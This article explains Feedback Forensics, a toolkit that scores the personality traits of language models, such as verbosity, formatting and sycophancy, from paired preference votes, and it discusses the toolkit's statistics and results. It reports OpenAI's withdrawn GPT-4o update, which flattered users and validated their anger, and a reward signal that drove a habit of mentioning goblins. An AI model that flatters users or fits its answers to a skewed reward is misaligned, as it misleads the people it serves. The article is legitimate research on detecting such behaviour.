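# Feedback Forensics: Arduin Findeis's toolkit for measuring the personality traits of AI models

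## What is Feedback Forensics, and why was it built?

Feedback Forensics is an open-source Python toolkit, with a companion web app, for measuring the "personality" of AI language models, meaning traits such as wordiness, formality, flattery and emoji use rather than accuracy. It can estimate which traits people tended to favour when voting between pairs of answers, and which traits one model shows more than another. Arduin Findeis led the project as a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge and wrote most of the software. The other contributors were Timo Kaufmann and Eyke Hüllermeier of LMU Munich and Robert Mullins, Findeis's supervisor. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a 2026 revision of the paper added newer models and more checks.

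In the paper's introductory example, several models correctly explain the acronym HTTP. In the revised version, GPT-5.5 answers in very few words, a Claude model and a Mistral model add bold type and emojis, and the Claude answer is the longest. A conventional benchmark, which compares each answer with a reference solution, would give them all the same mark, even though a daily user of one of these models would notice the difference at once.

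### Votes without reasons

Feedback Forensics analyzes preference data. Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two model responses, and a label marking which response an annotator preferred. Developers use this data to train models. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a "reward model" to predict which response people would pick, then adjust the chat model until its responses score well.

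The other use is ranking models. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now also known as LMArena, a user types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then ranks the models using a large number of these votes. Findeis's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), likens the procedure to a blind taste test. Nobody has to define a good answer in advance, so the site can compare models on tasks like creative writing, which have no answer key.

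The same convenience makes the votes hard to interpret. A voter who picks the left-hand response may have liked its facts, its bullet points or its compliments, but the dataset records only the choice. The leaderboard then combines votes cast for all these reasons into one score per model. The labels are also noisy. Findeis notes that 38.4% of the comparisons in one release of Chatbot Arena data ended in a tie, and in AlpacaEval, another preference dataset, human annotators agreed with one another only 65.7% of the time. Reading the pairs by hand to work out why people voted as they did is rarely practical when there are tens of thousands of them and the responses are long.

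This matters more because some of the hidden motives are bad. Researchers have found that human annotators sometimes favour assertive or grammatical answers over true ones, and that both human and AI annotators sometimes favour longer answers. A developer who trains on such votes may build the bias into the model, and a leaderboard that counts them will reward models that have it. Chatbot Arena's operators adjust their rankings for some known biases, such as a preference for heavy formatting or cheerful sentiment. But people can only correct for a bias they already suspect, and most earlier detection methods either needed specially collected data or dealt with things a program can easily count, such as length, rather than harder ones such as flattery.

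### What counts as personality

Findeis and colleagues define a personality trait as any characteristic that distinguishes a model's responses from those of other models and that people don't commonly consider a capability. This includes writing style but excludes coding skill. Traits are relative because they must distinguish one model from others, so if all chatbots opened with a compliment equally often, that habit would not be a trait of any of them. The revised version of the paper also ties the definition to a given set of prompts, since a model may seem chattier than others on one kind of request but not on another.

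The second condition is looser in practice. The standard list of 40 traits includes "is more factually correct" and "more strictly follows the requested output format", which most people would call capabilities. The revised version uses the phrase "personality and related behavioural traits", which fits the list better.

Other researchers have taken the word more literally and given models the tests that psychologists give to people. Many of these tests measure the "Big Five" dimensions of human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes one such study, in which researchers tested 18 models and concluded that they could measure a chatbot's personality reliably and shape it precisely. Findeis and colleagues accept that some concepts from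 human psychology transfer well to models, but they object to the tests' coverage. The usual Big Five inventories have no scale for verbosity, formatting, follow-up questions or refusal to answer, because they were designed for people, yet these are among the first things a user notices about a chatbot. Questionnaires also rely on a model's answers to test items, whereas Feedback Forensics uses its responses to the sort of requests that people really make.

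### The sycophantic update and the goblins

Findeis and colleagues say they built the tool because of recent mishaps. In both versions of the paper, they cite a ChatGPT update that OpenAI had to withdraw and complaints about a verbose, emoji-heavy version of Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. In the revised version, they add a stranger case, also from OpenAI, which became public only in April 2026.

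On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update was partly meant to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective", according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but it made the model sycophantic. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began a full return to the previous version the next day.

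OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on preference data, namely users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. By its early assessment, this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also noted that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Before launch, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. It knew that people approved of the model but hadn't measured what they were approving of, which is what Feedback Forensics is meant to do.

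In the other case, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward signal. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, the signal tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them.

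Goblin mentions also rose at nearly the same relative rate in outputs unrelated to the Nerdy personality. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which the model's own text about goblins went back into its training data. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. That model also mentioned goblins too often, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool.

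The goblin episode makes a weaker case for Feedback Forensics than the sycophancy episode does. The standard list of traits includes complimenting the user's question and agreeing with a user who is factually wrong, but nothing about mythical creatures. The toolkit can also search for new traits by itself, a capability stressed in the revised paper, but its main score favors traits that apply to many pairs of responses, so a word that appeared in one pair out of a hundred would barely register. OpenAI first measured the problem more simply, after a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal tics.

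### Inverse Constitutional AI

The search for new traits comes from an earlier method by largely the same team. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treated the interpretation of a preference dataset as a compression problem: replace thousands of votes with a few plain-language principles that would lead a reader to cast roughly the same votes. The name, which they shorten to ICAI, refers to constitutional AI, a technique from the AI company Anthropic. There, developers write a list of principles (the "constitution") and a language model judges responses by it, which yields feedback for training. ICAI runs the other way, from the judgements back to a constitution. Formally, it looks for

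$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ denotes the original votes, and $p_M(c)$ denotes the votes a language model $M$ produces when following the constitution $c$. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which they match, and $n$ limits the number of principles so that a person can still read the result.

The algorithm first shows a language model one pair of responses at a time, together with the vote, and prompts it for principles that would explain the vote. A typical proposal is "select the more polite output". Because the model processes each pair separately, it repeatedly produces the same idea in slightly different words. The software therefore converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups principles whose numbers are similar, and keeps one from each group at random.

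A language model then tests each remaining principle on the pairs. For each pair, it judges whether the first response fits the principle better, the second does, or the principle is not relevant. The software compares these answers with the real votes. It discards principles that do not help to reproduce the votes, as well as those relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs (the default threshold), and ranks the rest by the number of correct predictions minus incorrect ones. The top $n$ become the constitution.

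Findeis and colleagues tested whether a constitution made this way captures anything real by having a language model use it to label pairs that had played no part in writing it. Their hardest test used the 648 pairs of AlpacaEval with every vote reversed, so that the response people liked less counted as the winner. An AI judge with no constitution matched only 34% of the reversed labels. With a constitution drawn from half of the data, it matched 61% of the labels in the other half. The constitution evidently contained information about the votes that the judge would not have guessed. Still, 61% leaves a good deal unexplained, and the result depends on the judge. In a smaller run, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with constitutions that GPT-4o could follow. Findeis and colleagues also describe the compression as lossy and non-unique, so a second run may return a different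 list that fits about as well.

### What the toolkit changed, and how it came out

Feedback Forensics reuses ICAI's steps for proposing, grouping, thinning out and testing principles. It then scores each trait separately, on a scale from -1 to 1, instead of combining the remaining principles into one constitution. Running ICAI on two datasets produces two differently worded lists, which are hard to compare, whereas a fixed list scores every dataset on the same traits. Most of the paper's experiments therefore use the preset list and skip the search for new principles.

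The toolkit can also describe models, which ICAI was not designed to do. The software replaces the human vote with a label that always picks the response of one chosen model. If the more enthusiastic response in each pair usually comes from that model, it is more enthusiastic than the models it is compared with.

The software came out half a year before the paper. Safety CLI's *Feedback-forensics* (2025), a page that reproduces the project's change log, lists version 0.1.0 as "First pre-release". piwheels' *feedback-forensics* (2025), a page in an index of Python packages, dates version 0.1.2 to 11 March 2025 and version 0.4.3 to 3 July, with eleven versions in between. Version 0.1.5, released on 17 March, added Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement behind the main score. PyPI's *A tool to investigate your pairwise feedback data*, the page for the later version 0.5.0 on the main Python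 package index, describes the package only as a way to examine feedback and does not mention comparing models.

The first version of the paper appeared in September 2025. With it, Findeis and colleagues released the web app, which shows results for well-known models and preference datasets. They also released the annotations from their experiments, which record the AI judge's verdict on each trait for each pair of responses. The public annotation files omit the original datasets' prompts and responses but include identifiers for looking them up. People can also run the toolkit locally on their own votes. They need a table with three columns, for the two responses and the preferred one, and paid access to a language model that can act as judge.

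Findeis submitted the thesis in November 2025, and Cambridge published it in August 2026. One chapter adapts the paper and adds an application, in which Findeis used the toolkit with ICAI on models that label and summarise data for environmental disaster response, and found notable differences between them. In the paper's 2026 revision, Findeis and colleagues added confidence intervals and significance tests to the scores, used a second AI judge from a different company to check for favouritism, and corrected some small errors, including the number of comparisons in their human check, which was 101, not 100.

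## How does the tool turn pairs of responses into a trait score?

Feedback Forensics compares two sets of labels for the same pairs of responses. One set records which response a person preferred, or which one a chosen model wrote. The other records which response an AI judge thought showed more of a trait, such as friendliness. The trait scores above zero if the two sets match more often than by chance, and below zero if they match less often.

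### Labelling the pairs

Each pair of responses, A and B, gets one of four labels: A, B, both or neither. Findeis and colleagues work with pairs because picking the friendlier of two responses is often easier than scoring every response's friendliness on a consistent scale.

The human votes come with the dataset. The labels can instead mark the responses of a chosen "target model", in which case the software skips any pair where that model wrote both responses or neither.

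The trait labels come from an AI judge, which in most of the paper's experiments is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge receives both responses and a list of rules such as "Select the response that is more polite", and returns one verdict per rule. It may answer "None" if a rule does not apply, or "Both" if a yes-or-no rule fits both responses equally. Otherwise it has to choose one response, even when unsure. The judge can handle many traits in one call, which keeps costs low. All the new annotations in the revised paper cost slightly under $150. The software also shuffles the order in which the judge sees the two responses, which matters for the score.

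*Feedback Forensics Annotations*, hosted by the account rdnfn, illustrates the format of the released data with two very short stories about pets. In one, a black cat prowls moonlit rooftops. In the other, a golden retriever finds a lost toy. The human label selects the cat story, and the labels for two traits, "evokes a sense of mystery" and "features a more adventurous setting", agree with it. But the voter may have chosen that story for another reason, such as liking cats. Findeis and colleagues therefore call a trait "encouraged" when its labels correlate with the votes, and make no claim about what the voters intended.

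The judge labels traits without using the votes, so the same labels can be compared with votes from several groups. If a dataset contains votes from both experts and non-experts on the same pairs, the user pays for the trait labels only once.

### The 40 traits

The standard list covers five categories in the revised paper:

| Category | Traits |
|---|---|
| Format (8) | structured formatting, conciseness, verbosity, following the requested format, numbered lists, bold and italics, emojis, mathematical notation |
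| Tone (10) | emotion, friendliness, avoidance, creativity, empathy, optimism, politeness, enthusiasm, casual language, formal language |
| Engagement and sycophancy (10) | complimenting the user's question, agreeing with the user, agreeing even when the user is wrong, reinforcing the user's beliefs, reinforcing the user's anger, follow-up questions, rhetorical questions, active engagement, humour, personal pronouns |
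| Safety and harm (6) | less harmful information, ethical considerations, refusals, offensiveness, inappropriate language, suggesting illegal activities |
| Reasoning and justification (6) | factual correctness, confident statements, admitting limits or uncertainty, examples, references to sources, conclusions without full reasoning |

The first five traits in the engagement row relate most directly to sycophancy. For two of them, complimenting the question and agreeing with a user who is wrong, the reference is OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

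Findeis and colleagues drew candidate traits from research on known biases, online discussions of how models differ, and the output of two discovery tools: their own ICAI and other researchers' VibeCheck, which looks for differences in "vibe" between models. They preferred traits that several sources mentioned, that seemed likely to interest users, and that had "performed well empirically" in earlier experiments with the toolkit. The last criterion may make the toolkit look more informative than it would with an independently chosen list.

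Users can supply their own traits or have the software propose new ones with ICAI's method. In a trial on 1,000 pairs, ICAI proposed traits close to several already on the list, including conciseness, formality and empathy. It also proposed "level of detail", which is not on the list and is not quite the same as verbosity. VibeCheck's suggestions on the same data included completeness and technical complexity.

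### Relevance, kappa and strength

The toolkit calculates three numbers for each trait. Relevance is the share of pairs for which the judge picked one response over the other:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{n_{\text{valid}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

A pair doesn't count if neither response has the trait or if both have it equally. Relevance therefore measures how often the two responses differ in the trait, according to the judge. For example, politeness will have low relevance in a comparison of two extremely polite models.

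Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The calculation includes only pairs where each label selects one of the two responses. The toolkit sets $p_e$ to 0.5, so the formula reduces to $\kappa = 2p_o - 1$, which the web app's metric guide writes as $2 \times (\text{accuracy} - 0.5)$. Kappa is 1 if the labels always match, 0 if they match half the time and -1 if they never match.

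The main score, strength, is the product of the two:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

When no votes are ties, this has a simpler form. The simplification is a derivation from the paper's formulas, not one of its definitions. Suppose that the judge's label matches the vote on $a$ pairs and contradicts it on $d$ pairs, out of $n$ pairs in total. Relevance is then $(a+d)/n$, and the share of matches is $a/(a+d)$, so

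$$\text{strength} = \left(\frac{2a}{a+d} - 1\right) \times \frac{a+d}{n} = \frac{a-d}{n}$$

Strength is just agreements minus disagreements, divided by all pairs. (With tied votes the shortcut fails, because those pairs drop out of kappa while the judge's labels for them still count towards relevance.)

In the paper's sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the judge found that one response had more structured formatting than the other in 7,082. Kappa for this trait was about 0.24, which means that voters chose the more structured response in about 62% of those conversations (roughly 4,390) and the less structured one in 38% (roughly 2,690). Dividing the difference of 1,700 by all 10,000 conversations gives a strength of 0.17. This is the highest score of any trait in the Arena sample, so even the strongest pattern in a dataset can have a score that looks small on a scale from -1 to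 1.

The arithmetic is the same for models. Suppose a target model gives the friendlier answer to 300 of 500 prompts, the reference model does so for 100, and the judge sees no difference on the other 100. The target's strength for friendliness is (300 − 100)/500, or 0.4. Strengths close to 1 are much easier to reach when comparing models than with human votes, because the label always selects the same model and a model can show a trait very consistently.

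In the revised paper, Findeis and colleagues also give each strength a 95% confidence interval, based on 10,000 bootstrap samples drawn with replacement from the observed votes. For structured formatting, the interval is 0.16 to 0.19. They then use a one-tailed binomial test to check whether agreement differs from 50% in the direction observed, with a stricter threshold because they test many traits at once. Both methods account for chance in which pairs were sampled, but not for a judge that consistently misreads a trait, so a strength may be wrong even if its interval is narrow.

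### Why chance agreement is fixed at 50%

Cohen's kappa normally estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator picks each option. Two people who each pick the first response 90% of the time will agree on most pairs without reading them, and the usual formula subtracts this agreement. The AI judge, however, sees the responses in shuffled order, so even a strong preference for whichever response it sees first would not make it agree more often with a voter who has the same preference. A judge that ignored the content would match any voter half the time, including one who always picked the first response.

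Applying the usual estimate anyway can badly distort the score. In MultiPref, a dataset with votes from experts, non-experts and an AI model, the response stored second is the preferred one in 77% of the preference labels. The estimated chance level then ranges from 0.32 to 0.72 depending on the trait. Using this estimate changes the conciseness score from -0.29 to -0.06, so the score barely reflects a clear preference against short answers.

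The usual estimate of chance agreement doesn't work for comparisons between models. The software always stores the target model's response in the same position, so the target label is always the same, say A. The estimated chance of agreement and the observed agreement are then both equal to the share of pairs on which the judge selects A, so $p_o - p_e$ is zero whatever the model is like. When Findeis and colleagues tried this estimate on ten models and 40 traits, all 400 results were zero or undefined. In the Chatbot Arena sample, where the stored order is random, the estimate stays within 0.013 of 0.5, so choosing between it and 0.5 makes no practical difference.

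### What the weighting gains and hides

The toolkit ranks traits by strength, which puts structured formatting first in the Chatbot Arena sample. This ranking is a better guide to what training on the whole dataset would mostly reward than a ranking by kappa alone or by the plain percentage of agreement, which gives the same order as kappa. Either of those would put "is more offensive" first, with a kappa of 0.74. The judge found a difference in offensiveness in only 70 of the 10,000 pairs, and the more offensive response won about 61 of them, so the trait's strength is only 0.005.

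The weighting gives rare traits low scores, because a trait's strength can never exceed its relevance in size. Agreeing with a user who is factually wrong is relevant to about 5% of the Arena pairs. Its kappa is 0.29, so voters chose the more agreeable response in nearly two thirds of those pairs, but its strength is only 0.02. Even if they had chosen it every time, its strength would have been about 0.05, well below that of structured formatting. Readers who look only at the top of the strength ranking could therefore miss a rare but serious habit. Findeis and colleagues recognise that rarer traits can be interesting, and they let users sort by kappa instead of the default, strength.

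Relevance also depends on how the judge interprets the wording of a rule. In the Arena sample, the judge found "more verbose" relevant to 96% of pairs and "more concise" to only 47%, though the two seem like opposites. Perhaps it applies "concise" only to answers that are actually brief. Because of this gap, verbosity has the larger strength in size (0.16, against -0.09 for conciseness), even though conciseness has the larger kappa (-0.20, against 0.16). Small differences in strength between two traits may therefore come from the phrasing of the rules.

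### Checking the judge against people

The trait scores depend on the AI judge labelling responses roughly as a person would. Findeis and colleagues knew of no earlier test of whether AI models can label personality traits, as opposed to general preferences, so they ran their own. One team member labelled the response pairs for the first version of the paper and a second did so for the revision, giving two sets of human labels for 101 random Chatbot Arena comparisons and ten traits.

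The labellers worked without seeing the judge's verdicts. For each trait, they decided whether it applied to the pair and, if it did, which response showed it more. The team merged the two sets of labels by a lenient rule. If only one person thought a trait applied, the team kept that person's choice. If the labellers picked opposite responses, the team marked the trait as irrelevant.

Against these merged labels, the judge from the main experiments picked the same response 88% of the time on average, counting only pairs where both the judge and the merged label considered the trait relevant. (The figure in the first version, with one labeller, was 86%.) The average conceals large differences between traits:

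| Trait | Judge matches human choice | The two people match on choice | The two people agree on relevance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 95% | 89% | 0.21 |
| More concise | 95% | 89% | 0.23 |
| More structured formatting | 89% | 92% | 0.43 |
| More polite | 87% | 100% | 0.09 |
| More confident statements | 84% | 67% | 0.10 |
| Follows requested format more strictly | 67% | 50% | 0.16 |
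| More factually correct | 64% | 90% | 0.61 |
| More avoidant tone | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| Refuses to answer | 100% | 100% | 0.74 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |

Three perfect scores, all on traits that are fairly easy to spot, pull the average up. The mean for the other seven traits is 83%. The scores for some of the rarer traits are also based on only a handful of pairs. The merging rule removes pairs on which the two people contradicted each other, so the judge was not tested on some of the hardest cases.

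The judge did worst on factual correctness, matching people 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The question itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since the two people agreed on 90% of the pairs that both considered relevant. Factual correctness nevertheless has the third-highest strength in the Arena sample, at 0.11. The judge's labels for it also tend to agree with its labels for structure, length, examples and confidence. Findeis and colleagues think that such links are often real but that the judge's biases may exaggerate them. If the judge's labels for factual correctness partly reflect polish, a high score for that trait may partly reflect a preference for polished answers.

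Both the human labellers and the judge were less reliable at identifying whether a trait applied at all. The two labellers agreed on relevance 82% of the time, but chance alone would produce much of that agreement, and their mean kappa was only 0.34. For politeness it was 0.09, hardly better than chance. The judge agreed with the merged labels on relevance 80% of the time on average, but only 59% of the time for conciseness. Strength is kappa multiplied by relevance, so this uncertainty directly affects the main score, and the sign of a strong result is more trustworthy than its exact size.

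When Findeis and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash three times and kept only unanimous verdicts, its agreement with human choices rose from 88% to 95%, and from 64% to 78% on factual correctness. Part of this gain may come from dropping doubtful pairs, because any split verdict becomes "not relevant". OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, also with three votes, averaged 94% and reached 96% on factual correctness. The team considered the improvement from voting too small to justify tripling the cost, and GPT-5-mini was more expensive because it generated many reasoning tokens. For users not limited by cost, they recommend GPT-5-mini or a larger model with several votes. The total bill was under $150, so many users could afford this, and it is probably worth the money for anyone interested in factual correctness.

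The most important gap is sycophancy. The team chose the ten traits by taking the five highest and five lowest scorers in the Arena data according to an earlier judge, GPT-4o-mini, and none of the five sycophancy traits was among them. The only trait from the engagement category is ending with a follow-up question, which a simple program could almost detect. No human labels in the study show whether the judge can detect flattery or identify when a response gives in to a mistaken user. The second ability looks especially doubtful, because it depends on identifying the user's mistake, and the judge did worst on factual correctness.

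In November 2026 the team had six models label the same 101 comparisons: Gemini 2.5 Flash again and five newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and the team also prepared a stricter set of labels that keeps a vote only if it was the same in both orders. The human labels used for comparison still cover only the original ten traits.

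## Which traits do human votes reward, and do those traits explain the votes?

In all three preference datasets that Findeis and colleagues analysed, people chose the longer, more structured response more often than chance. The datasets differ much more on tone, refusals and flattery.

The Chatbot Arena sample has 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024, taken from a public release of 100,000. MultiPref, which Lester James Miranda and colleagues described in a 2025 conference paper, has about 10,000 pairs. Each pair has two labels from human experts, two from non-experts and one from the model GPT-4-Turbo. The prompts come from older collections, including Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM, a 2024 dataset from Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, has about 8,000 conversations on controversial or value-laden topics.

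| Trait (strength) | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref, all human votes | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| More examples | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| More formal language | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| More polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
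| More ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Refuses to answer | -0.05 | 0.01 | -0.05 |
| More concise | -0.09 | -0.29 | -0.23 |

Both versions of the paper give these scores.

### Length and formatting

Structured formatting has the highest strength in the Arena sample but only the tenth highest in PRISM, because its relevance there is low. The judge found a difference in structure in only 20% of PRISM pairs, against 71% in the Arena sample. Conversations about values rarely need headings and lists. Where there was a difference, the more structured response won about 73% of the votes in PRISM and only 62% in the Arena sample, so PRISM's voters probably care about formatting at least as much. Formatting leads the Arena ranking mainly because so many Arena pairs differ in it.

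Length is simpler because the judge labels one response as longer in at least 94% of pairs in every dataset. The longer response won about 58% of Arena votes, 64% of PRISM votes and 68% of human votes in MultiPref.

In MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labelled the same pairs of responses. Findeis and colleagues split the expert labels into two sets, each covering every pair once, and did the same with the non-expert labels. Verbosity has a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two expert sets, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 in GPT-4-Turbo's labels. Experts chose the longer response about 66% of the time, while non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo chose it about 70% of the time. Two sets from the same group never differ by more than 0.02 on any trait, so the gap between experts and non-experts is probably real.

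Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI models may follow simpler rules of thumb, which a list of simple traits captures better. That is plausible, but experts would also get lower scores on these traits if they voted on the accuracy of technical details or voted erratically. GPT-4-Turbo's lead over non-experts is negligible for length and clearer for formatting (0.29, against 0.25 and 0.26). Some of that lead may arise because a language model also produced the trait labels, and two models may assess a response similarly.

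### Tone and refusals

PRISM's voters favoured polite and formal responses and slightly disfavoured casual ones. Arena voters were almost evenly split on politeness, although the judge rated one response more polite than the other in 42% of their pairs.

The datasets differ more on refusals. When only one of two Arena responses refused to answer, the refusal lost about 88% of the time. In PRISM it lost about two thirds of the time, and in MultiPref it won 59% of the votes. Pairs in which one response was more offensive than the other are rare in every dataset. In those pairs, the more offensive response usually won in the Arena sample, but it lost about 85% of the time in MultiPref and 72% in PRISM.

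The difference most likely comes from whose prompts the voters are judging. Arena users write their own prompts, so when a model refuses, they don't get what they asked for. MultiPref's annotators judge answers to other people's prompts, some of which come from a collection about harmlessness, so a refusal may look sensible to them. Findeis and colleagues warn that even the same annotators may encourage different traits in different contexts.

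In the first version of the paper, Findeis and colleagues showed how much the task matters within Chatbot Arena by separating out three kinds of writing:

| Trait (strength) | Professional emails | CVs and cover letters | Songwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | -0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| More concise | 0.10 | -0.06 | -0.12 |
| More formal language | -0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| More structured formatting | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
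| More personal pronouns | -0.10 | -0.04 | 0.07 |

Voters preferred shorter emails and longer songs. They also preferred less formal emails and more formal CVs, and these preferences nearly cancel out in the overall score for formality. A strength near zero can therefore mean that voters don't care about a trait, or that they want it in some tasks and dislike it in others. The revised paper omits this breakdown by task. The first version gave no confidence intervals, and each task can only cover a small part of the 10,000 conversations, so the -0.03 for verbosity in emails may well be zero, though the reversal on conciseness looks more reliable.

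### Do voters reward sycophancy?

The sycophancy traits all have low strengths, none above 0.06 in any dataset. But they apply to few pairs, so it is more useful to look at how often the more sycophantic response won when the judge saw a difference. The table shows the share of pairs to which each trait applies and how often the response showing more of it won the vote. The second figure is converted from the paper's kappa values.

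| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliments the user's question | 17%, won 56% | 14%, won 74% | 7%, won 58% |
| Agrees more with the user | 11%, won 66% | 4%, won 52% | 11%, won 56% |
| Agrees even if factually incorrect | 5%, won 64% | 2%, won 32% | 5%, won 46% |
| Reinforces the user's beliefs | 5%, won 68% | 2%, won 50% | 8%, won 56% |

A fifth trait, reinforcing the user's anger, is too rare to measure.

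Arena voters clearly favoured agreement, even in the roughly 500 pairs where the judge thought the more agreeable response was endorsing a mistake. This fits OpenAI's remark, after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. MultiPref's annotators tended to vote against agreeing with a mistaken user (kappa -0.36), and the response that went along with the mistake lost about two thirds of the time. But they did like compliments, which won 74% of their votes. In PRISM, the result for agreeing with a mistaken user is too close to zero to show a preference either way.

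The labels may not be good enough to show that the public rewards sycophancy and trained annotators punish it. The judge matched people on only 64% of choices about factual correctness. If it makes the same factual error as the user, it will miss the sycophantic response. If it wrongly treats the user's claim as false, it will label a correct answer as sycophantic, and voters who prefer that answer will appear to reward sycophancy.

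Requests for one-sided writing could cause a different confusion. Suppose a user asks for a speech defending a conspiracy theory, and one model writes it while the other objects. The judge might reasonably label the first response as more agreeable despite the facts, but the user may have voted for it only because it did what they asked. Given how strongly Arena voters disliked refusals, some of the 64% may come from pairs like this. Reading a few dozen of the 500 pairs would be a quick way to check.

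### Why a correlation isn't yet an explanation

The toolkit scores each trait separately, but traits often occur together. A longer response, for instance, has room for more examples and headings. Strength does not separate the effects of these traits, so a trait that voters ignore can still get a high score if it often occurs with one they reward.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose voters care only about length and choose the longer response 70% of the time, and suppose the longer response has more examples in 90% of pairs. The response with more examples then wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the votes. "Provides more examples" gets a kappa of 0.32, although nobody wanted examples. In general, if length is all that matters,

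$$\kappa_{\text{votes, examples}} = \kappa_{\text{votes, length}} \times \kappa_{\text{length, examples}}$$

which is 0.4 × 0.8 here.

If voters were responding only to length, no trait could have a larger kappa than verbosity. In the Arena sample, verbosity has a kappa of 0.16, while structured formatting and examples both have 0.24 and factual correctness has 0.35. So voters may be responding to more than length, but the comparison is rough. The kappa for verbosity covers nearly all pairs, including those whose lengths differ by only a few words. No voter would notice such a small difference, so these pairs lower the kappa. The kappa for factual correctness is also doubtful, because the judge's labels for it may partly reflect polish.

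Chatbot Arena's operators have tried to separate these influences by regression since August 2024. The site normally gives each model a score $\beta$ such that the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. In their method, "style control", Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the two responses as a further predictor:

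$$P(\text{left response wins}) = \sigma(X\beta + Z\gamma)$$

Here $X$ records which two models competed, $Z$ holds the differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference matters. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. They divide the difference in length by the combined length, so 20 extra words matter a great deal when the shorter answer has 20 words and hardly at all when it has 500. (Length is actually counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The resulting scores estimate how the models would rank if their styles were equal.

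GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues found that length was the dominant style factor and formatting was secondary, but in Feedback Forensics the two are nearly tied on Arena votes from the same summer. These results are compatible because the methods differ. Style control accounts for how much longer a response is and estimates the effect of formatting with length held constant, whereas the toolkit only records which response is longer and scores formatting without controlling for length. Much of formatting's 0.17 may therefore be due to length.

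Regression also has limits. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. Style control would attribute some of that improvement to length and lower the model's score accordingly. They hoped to settle the matter with randomised trials. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended the method to emojis and sentiment, which raise the same problem because a cheerful answer may also be a good one.

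The two approaches could be combined. Li and colleagues point out that the style features could come from a model, so the toolkit's 40 trait labels could go into the same regression. The estimates would be unreliable for traits that nearly always appear together, but they would show which traits still predict votes after controlling for length. The Feedback Forensics paper doesn't include this analysis.

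Findeis and colleagues claim only a correlation, but reply that it matters because votes that happen to favour a trait can affect both training and rankings, even if nobody intended it. This is a good answer about training, since a reward model learns whatever predicts the votes. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to fix the problem, because the strength score is the same whether people choose long answers because they are padded or because they are complete. Penalising length will improve the model in the first case and make it worse in the second.

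### Do other tools find the same traits?

For the revised paper, Findeis and colleagues ran the toolkit alongside ICAI and VibeCheck on 1,000 MultiPref pairs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in all three. They first compared expert with non-expert votes. The Feedback Forensics results again showed that both groups favoured the same traits and that non-experts favoured most of them more strongly. For verbosity, the strength was 0.35 for non-experts and 0.23 for experts.

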